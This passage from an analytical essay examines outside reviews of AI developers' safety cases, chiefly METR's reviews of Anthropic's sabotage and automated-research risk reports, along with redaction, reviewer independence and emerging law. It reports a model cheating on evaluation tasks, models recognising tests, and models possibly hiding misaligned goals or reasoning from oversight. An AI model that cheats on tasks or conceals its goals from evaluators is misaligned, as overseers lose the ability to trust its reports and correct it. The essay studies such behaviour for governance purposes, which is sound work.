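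Bringing experts together helps only if one of them has the relevant knowledge. The disputed step in the Clark case was statistical, but Meadow was a paediatrician and Berry a pathologist. A dispute about whether M's proxy tasks resemble real laboratory work likewise needs people who have done that work and people who know how to test models.

### Where the comparison with courts fails

Courts usually judge past events, while a safety case makes a prediction. A judge has to decide on the evidence the parties bring, but a reviewer who is unsure about the system can ask for another trial run or allow a limited release. The parties to a lawsuit also speak for themselves, whereas the people the system might endanger take no part in its review unless someone represents them.

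The benzene case is a closer match than most because it concerned future harm. But Stevens could suggest medical tests that would show whether OSHA had set a limit too high, possibly before workers suffered permanent damage, whereas the first clear sign that a reviewer was wrong about M could be an attack.

Appeals correct some mistakes, but slowly. The Supreme Court ruled on OSHA's benzene limit more than two years after the agency issued it, and Clark spent more than three years in prison before an appeal succeeded. A developer may release several new models in that time, and if a model's weights have already spread, a successful appeal can't recall them.

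## Outside review of developers' safety claims

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's arguments about the risks of its own models. METR usually agreed that the risk was low, but often thought Anthropic had not shown it.

### Two reviews of sabotage risk

The series began with sabotage, which here means a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic claimed that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It argued that the models were unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that lasted across conversations.

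For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided the unredacted text, a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and sample data from its tests. METR also listed the assumptions it expected to rely on and asked Anthropic whether each was true. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions in its reasoning. Such pressure makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence of good intentions. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its argument.

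METR's main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might act on misaligned goals, or recognise a test, by something like instinct, without reasoning about it in writing. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because the model's abilities were so limited. It also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing staff who had not seen them, which is about as far as any reviewer has gone in testing a developer's account. It managed only one interview, which is a very limited check, though that employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's answers.

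In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar argument about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic again claimed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It gave METR the full text of its report, including five passages withheld from the public, and answered more than two dozen questions.

METR was unconvinced by Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. METR had also caught the model cheating in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with 5 for the previous model, although its checks on the two models were not identical. Cheating is much less serious than a hidden plan,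 but Anthropic's assessment had missed some misbehaviour of this kind, so it might also have missed worse misbehaviour.

Private access sometimes left the reviewers less sure of the evidence. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments on covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably worse at the task than the published score suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's skill at sabotage, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

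### A survey of 16 people

The next review, published in May, concerned the risk that AI could automate research and development, including research into weapons or into more capable AI. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe of this kind from Opus 4.6, or from any less capable model it had made, was very low. As METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets it out, the argument comes to four steps:

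1. Opus 4.6 can't easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It therefore can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research serves as an early indicator for other fields, so the model can't automate those either.
4. The risk is therefore very low.

Models already did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that those tests could no longer rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could take over an entry-level researcher's job within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

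The lowest answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 45 percent. METR therefore concluded that the answers to this question were compatible with any probability from 0 to 50 percent, far too wide a range to support a claim of "very low". It suggested adding an option for less than 1 percent or letting people enter any figure. METR also wanted a larger sample, but considered the sample size a minor fault. That seems right, since more people choosing the same answer would not have narrowed the range.

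The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model needed ASL-4 protection. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 did not give the reassuring answer at first. Three thought the model was likely to meet the threshold, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But nobody asked the other 11 whether they had underrated the model, so the follow-up could reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it.

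One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR proposed a more accurate summary: 15 people put the chance below 50 percent, some only after a follow-up, and one did not directly answer. The correction changes the total by one, but it matters because Anthropic had claimed that nobody disagreed.

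METR also doubted that staff can judge such things well, because it had run trials comparing people's impressions of AI tools with their measured output. In the best known of these, from 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower.

Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps elsewhere in the argument. First, Anthropic gave no reason for thinking that AI research would be automated before research on weapons or cyberattacks. METR thought this order likely, but wanted an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing the fields. Second, the step from "can't fully automate research" to "low risk" was weak, because progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment and analysed every result while people only chose the direction.

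### Why a reviewer should give two verdicts

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but judged that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show this. It relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

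A reviewer can be right both to accept a developer's conclusion and to say that the survey cited for it adds hardly any support, as an invented example shows. Suppose the reviewer starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the model can automate AI research. The survey would give a reassuring result with a probability of 90 percent if the model lacks the ability, and 60 percent if it has it. A reassuring result then lowers the reviewer's estimate from 10 percent to about 7 percent. Now suppose that months of public use would have revealed the ability nine times out of ten if the model had it, and would never have raised a false alarm. If public use revealed nothing, that alone lowers the estimate from 10 percent to about 1 percent.

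If METR had said only that it agreed, readers would reasonably have assumed that the survey worked. Anthropic could then have used the same kind of survey for a stronger model, which might lack the reassuring outside evidence. Even for Opus 4.6, that evidence came too late to justify the release, because a record of public use begins only after release. A model that a company uses only internally may never have such a record.

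METR's objections were undercutting defeaters, meaning that they challenged the support for the claim but gave no reason to think it false. If METR had said only that the evidence was inadequate, readers might still have concluded that the model was dangerous. Redwood reached the same two judgements two months later in its analysis of the risk update for Claude Mythos Preview.

The two verdicts also call for different responses. If the developer bears the burden of proof, an inadequate argument doesn't meet it, even if the reviewer believes the conclusion. But the argument may be easy to fix. Here Anthropic could have added the outside evidence and rewritten the survey without changing the model.

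METR published two versions of the review. One judged the text as it stood on 27 April, and the other allowed for corrections that Anthropic was expected to make, including one about the missing answer. Keeping both versions preserves a public record of the original error even after it is corrected.

### The August report and what lay behind it

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its estimate for automated research at "low" but was noticeably less sure of it.

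In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the first of these judgements for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who work only from a developer's report can check whether its conclusions follow from the facts it gives, but they are much less likely to discover that one of those facts is wrong. METR had discovered such an error in 2025 by asking further questions about training.

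METR had far more access for the two documents it published on 5 November. Over 11 weeks, its staff held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and Anthropic's own analyses. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the staff involved judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

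The public evidence for this estimate includes an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's staff said that AI was mostly assisting human researchers, not working alone. METR had said in May that Anthropic's argument, which considered only full automation, left out this possibility.

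METR again relied partly on what staff said about their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is hard to reconcile with research moving only twice as fast, unless most of the saved time goes to work that contributes little to progress or people overestimate the benefit. METR acknowledged that such reports are difficult to interpret.

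In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

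Readers can't confirm that criticism from the published figures. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If progress runs at twice its former pace and AI accounts for 60 percent of the extra speed, then AI alone would make research about 1.6 times as fast, which fits Anthropic's statement. METR's estimate is also for October, two months after the report came out. The criticism may well be correct, but it must rest largely on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

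### Redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them

METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

According to METR, Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers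 "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

The safety reason for redaction is serious, because a faster race would leave everyone less time to make models safe. But it supports the same redactions as the commercial reason, so outsiders cannot tell which of the two led to a particular redaction. According to NDTV, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave the company more reason than usual to protect its methods.

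A reviewer can help by judging the redactions as well as the argument. In the March review, METR assessed how much the five withheld passages covered, whether the stated reason was fair, whether the need for secrecy outweighed the public's interest, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. It found all five redactions justified on balance, though it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one of them with little downside. Readers of that review lost little, because the withheld text had not greatly influenced METR's conclusions. In November, the withheld evidence was central, so a list of what is missing can't substitute for it.

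A second reviewer could see the full evidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts the redactions as necessary for getting the assessment at all, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

### Who else could do the reviewing

A developer's own staff can see more than outside reviewers but can publish less. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews the company's risk arguments, and METR received drafts of the team's critiques. An internal team doesn't have to negotiate for access or wait for a confidentiality agreement. But its members work for the company whose argument they criticise, so their approval is more credible once an outsider has also read the critique.

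Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, and can draw on classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute in Britain and CAISI in the United States have both found problems that developers then had to deal with or explain. But they have mostly tested models, and testing a model would not have revealed many of the points disputed in METR's reviews, such as how Anthropic had worded a survey. Both institutes have also generally relied on developers' cooperation to get access to models before release.

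Developers can test one another's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. A rival has the skill to find faults and no reason to play them down, though two companies that expect to test each other again may both be lenient. Limited access to evidence is a larger problem. Anthropic withheld evidence from METR's readers because other developers might use it, and the same concern would apply to showing it to OpenAI.

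METR has also assessed several companies together. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR might disclose, but had no editorial control over the public report, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls repeated assessments of whole companies much more promising for misalignment risk than reviewing one model at its public release. The November findings support this view, since the acceleration came from models that Anthropic had not released.

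Embedded evaluators would go further by working inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Being there every day, they could notice a problem that nobody thought to put in a report, such as a filter that has stopped running. The arrangement resembles Ryan Greenblatt's proposal that outsiders write risk reports from within. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators and named METR as a suitable choice, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the idea. McCandlish said that METR's work on acceleration was separate from this commitment and began well before it, but that it illustrated why evaluators are useful.

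Embedding evaluators in a company does not by itself allow them to publish what they find. The METR review with the deepest access also had the most evidence redacted. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions. Rotating evaluators would reduce that risk, but would also lose some of the knowledge that makes them useful.

### Who pays, who asks and who may publish

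METR's *Featured Research* page states that the organisation takes no payment for this work. METR is funded by donations, but companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its other research. A company could respond to a harsh review by withdrawing the access METR's work depends on. METR's record is somewhat reassuring, because it has publicly told Anthropic that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that the company's report understated the pace of its research, and Anthropic later gave METR more access.

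If a reviewer has commercial ties to a developer, an unfavourable finding could damage the reviewer's own business. Accenture, a consulting firm, would face this risk if it reviewed Anthropic's safety claims, because it formed a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. Disclosing the tie would help readers discount a favourable verdict, but would not remove the reviewer's incentive to reach one.

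The choice of questions can shape a review as much as money does. METR framed the main questions of its November assessment itself, but the agreed scope of the interviews excluded particularly sensitive subjects. METR also says, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that Anthropic declined to provide relevant information in a few cases. An honest reviewer can still miss a problem outside the agreed scope, so the scope needs to be public too.

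The terms of publication have varied from one review to the next:

| Review | Anthropic's rights before publication | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | To review the text, on an informal understanding that this was to prevent leaks | Nothing |
| March 2026, sabotage | To redact or veto | METR reworded one minor point |
| May 2026, automated research | To redact or veto | No redactions |
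| October 2026, misalignment | To redact or veto | No redactions; METR made minor changes after feedback |
| November 2026, acceleration | To redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

A developer's power to veto a review is more dangerous than a power to redact it, even if the veto is never used. Readers see only the reviews that the developer allowed, and a reviewer who knows this may soften a finding in advance. For the reviews of March and May, Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way. This was a useful safeguard, because people would have noticed if the review never appeared. METR said in both reviews that it wanted future agreements to cover only redactions. Unless a law requires an audit, a developer can refuse such terms or choose a more accommodating reviewer.

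## How common standards are being made

Anthropic and METR had to negotiate the terms of every review because there was no common standard for what a review should contain. A standard for safety cases could specify the form of the argument, the quality of the evidence, the acceptable level of risk, or the competence of the people who check the case. Agreeing on one of these does not settle the others.

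Two safety cases can use the same notation but differ in their evidence, thresholds and review. Suppose two developers each claim, like the developer of M, that their model gives novices no meaningful uplift. Their diagrams have the same structure, but one developer has tested 75 people per group and the other 500. Even after they agree on 500, one treats an increase of 5 percentage points as too small to matter, while the other allows only 1. If both settle on 1 point, one may have a reviewer with laboratory experience who sees that the exercises leave out the hardest step, while the other's reviewer may approve an identical case.

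### Standards for the form of a case

Form is the easiest of the four to agree on, and engineers have already standardized it. The second part of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, an international standard for systems and software, covers assurance cases, which include safety cases. It requires a top claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. According to the scope statement of its 2011 edition, it places no requirements on the quality of the contents, so a developer could comply with a complete set of claims supported only by a worthless trial.

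UL 4600, the standard for self-driving vehicles, lists topics that a safety case has to address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety for the vehicle.

AISI's templates supply part of the argument as well as its layout, so a developer can reuse the branches of the cyber template and add its own tests. Definitions have also spread through reuse. Feakins and colleagues note that two widely read documents, the *Singapore Consensus* and the *International AI Safety Report*, define safety cases by citing Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues.

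Copying also spreads weaknesses. A developer that adopts the cyber template inherits its weakly supported branch on novel attacks. Clymer and colleagues gave little detail when they suggested reading a risk case alongside the safety case, and the *International AI Safety Report* repeats the suggestion.

### What companies have in common

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes reports on its members' shared practices. METR, an outside organization, has compared companies' safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a framework, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one.

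All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight specify when the company would halt development. Only seven include a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities in tests, although an inability argument is weak without such testing.

Shared terms can hide disagreement about risk. Microsoft and OpenAI both have risk levels called High and Critical. Microsoft rates a model Critical if it makes it much easier for people with little skill to produce and use a known biological weapon. OpenAI could rate the same model only High, which is its level for models that help with known threats.

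### What the law requires developers to argue

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only rule in the table that clearly requires a developer to argue that its model's risks are acceptable. The table describes the two California bills as their sponsors proposed them in 2025.

| Rule | What it requires | Who receives the material | Who checks | Reasoned justification? |
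|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | A report on each model that justifies in detail why its risks are acceptable, with what safety margins, and under what conditions the justification would fail | The European Commission's AI Office | The AI Office; independent evaluators usually test the model too | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | A public safety framework that the company follows, and a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model | The public; the state's emergency office gets summaries of risks from internal use | The attorney general | No, disclosure |
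| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A similar framework, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | The public and an office in the Department of Financial Services | That office and the attorney general | No, disclosure |
| California, SB 813 (bill) | Optional certification, in return for a defence against some lawsuits | A private certifying body | That body, which the attorney general would have to approve | Depends on the body |
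| California, AB 1405 (bill) | Enrolment of AI auditors with the state | A state agency | The agency, which would also take complaints | No, covers auditors only |

The EU code comes close to requiring a safety case, because signatories must state the conditions under which their safety justification would fail, which are called defeaters in safety cases. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies don't need the AI Office's approval before releasing a model, though the Commission can demand information and impose fines.

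The code largely lets developers decide what level of risk to accept. Measure 4.1, which METR quotes, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so a developer always has a higher tier to watch for. Two developers could still define that tier very differently, and the AI Office would have to decide whether each had justified its choice.

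SB 53 mainly lets California act against a company that breaks its own rules or misleads the public about them, so a weak framework can be lawful if the company follows it. But the framework must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a standards body wrote good rules for uplift trials, companies in California would have to say what they had done about them, even without a new law.

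New York came closer to regulating the risk itself with a bill its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state dropped that prohibition when it amended the act to resemble SB 53.

A company can use one document for both SB 53 and the EU code, as OpenAI does with its Frontier Governance Framework (2026). The EU code also requires a justification for each model, which SB 53 does not.

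### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. Confirming that a company follows its controls does not establish that those controls are good enough.

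Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, a large developer would need a third party to certify only that it complied with its chosen framework, while a licensed verifier would judge whether a *very* large developer's practices were adequate, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, who could see unredacted records at any time. They would assess whether the developer achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

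This would give outsiders a legal right to evidence that METR could obtain only by agreement. It would also give private verifiers much of the power to decide what "acceptable" means. Each developer would hire its own verifier, so lenient verifiers might attract more business unless the department kept the standards consistent.

A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A poor safety argument would not be enough to justify suspension without a finding of imminent danger. The burden of proof for an emergency order would remain with the government.

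The bill is not law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). At the start of December, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

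The original was meant to create what Rep. Jay Obernolte's office called "a uniform national standard" instead of differing state rules. Trahan's version would override only state laws that are less strict than its own rules. It would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. If a bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it lapses and must be reintroduced.

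### Developers as drafters

AI companies have also been drafting the laws they want to be governed by. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how OpenAI published a full federal framework on 2 June 2026, while the federal government was still looking for its own approach. OpenAI published it the day after a White House order on AI and in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders.

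Anthropic took a draft bill to lawmakers in the autumn, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Under the draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

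Requiring a judge's approval serves the legitimate aim of protecting a company against an arbitrary order. Anthropic had reason to want this protection, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But a judge needs time and evidence to decide, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

Developers should help write test methods, because few other people know how to get the best performance from a frontier model. But developers have a much weaker claim to set the powers of the body that checks them. Even technical choices can serve a company's interests, for example by producing a test that suits its own model or costs more than smaller rivals can afford. Accredited American standards bodies try to limit this by balancing the interests on their committees so that no one group dominates.

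Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, would have a public body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, write the safety standards. Independent auditors would check before release that a developer met them. This would keep developers from writing the standards that bind them, although the institute would probably still depend on developers for much of its information.

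### OpenAI's proposals for shared standards

In September 2026 OpenAI called on the United States to lead work on international technical standards for frontier AI. It wanted national AI safety institutes and other technical bodies to agree on how to measure capability, assess progress towards recursive self-improvement, oversee automated research and report incidents. Countries would share a severity scale and a reporting threshold. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI said the standards would not automatically create requirements for licensing, pre-release review or approval.

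Under this proposal, governments using the same tests could compare their results more easily, and a common incident scale would help them recognise when the same problem occurs in two countries. Two governments could still disagree about whether to allow a model, even if they had measured it in the same way.

OpenAI went further on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold's requirement would concern monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI argued that its September pause had been costly and that it couldn't tell whether rivals were working to comparable standards.

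Like a safety case, the proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it doesn't settle who would judge the demonstration. Infocom, a Greek technology site, points out that OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

### Why one score is hard to compare

OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the logarithm of its perplexity over N tokens is

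L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics, where lower is better. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

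Perplexity is attractive because it has stayed useful while models outgrew one benchmark after another. It may also track progress better than computing power, which SB 53 uses to decide which models it covers. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing development, but preferred it to computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

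Comparing companies is difficult, as Pachocki acknowledges. One reason is that they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose laboratory A splits a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and averages 0.80 per token, while laboratory B splits it into 200 tokens and averages 1.00. Both total 200 (250 × 0.80 and 200 × 1.00), so the models predict the passage equally well, but a common limit of 0.85 per token would stop A and let B continue. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this discrepancy.

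No such correction exists for the choice of text. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which outsiders can't use to test a rival's model or to verify OpenAI's figures. A neutral body could test every company's models on the same secret collection of text, but a model trained mostly on code would still do unusually well on code. Pachocki himself notes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of their training data. A developer could exploit the same effect by training less on the kind of text in the test to stay formally below a threshold.

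Perplexity also doesn't measure gains made after a model has learned to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without improving its perplexity. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore need very different safeguards. Perplexity could be a reasonable trigger for requiring a new safety case, but the developer would still have to explain in it what harm the model could do and what prevents that harm.

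### Fixed rules or case-by-case argument

Clymer and colleagues suggested turning safety-case arguments into hard standards. Feakins and colleagues at York object that this defeats the purpose of a safety case, because a hard standard is static while a safety case changes with the system. Safety cases also belong to a kind of regulation in which the authority sets the goal and the operator argues that its own system meets that goal in its own setting.

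Fixed rules are easiest to justify when reviewers keep seeing the same argument. If they have accepted it for ten similar models, examining it again for the eleventh may add little. Rules also treat competitors alike, which OpenAI says it wants. They are easier to enforce too, because an attorney general can prove that a company skipped a required test far more easily than that its reasoning was poor. Goal-setting worked offshore partly because the regulator could reject a safety case, a power that no regulator in the table clearly has over a frontier model.

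The York researchers are right that a rule can become dangerous once the assumption behind it no longer holds. Pachocki expects the main current methods of auditing a model's alignment to get worse as models improve, and models to recognise tests more often. A rule that approved any model with a clean audit would therefore become less reliable as models became more dangerous. Rules can also be too strict. A rule against releasing models that match experts on biology questions would now block most frontier models, even though novices using high-scoring models gained no clear advantage in the laboratory.

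But the objection is too broad if it rules out every fixed requirement. Under the rule "Do not release a model unless its developer registered the uplift trial's margin in advance", the developer must still make a full safety case. "Release any model that scores below 60" replaces the case. If the first rule becomes outdated, it wastes effort or delays a harmless model, whereas the second would let a dangerous one through. Accepted practice can therefore safely become a minimum condition for evidence much sooner than it can become a sufficient condition for release. The FDA's limits for diabetes drugs were minimum conditions, because a drug that met them still needed benefits that justified its risks.

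A fixed pass mark also gives developers a reason to keep trying. If a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of passing a test by luck, a developer that submits five slightly different versions has about a 41 percent chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, if the results are independent). The rule would need to account for failed attempts, and someone would have to judge whether a new version was different enough to be tested again.
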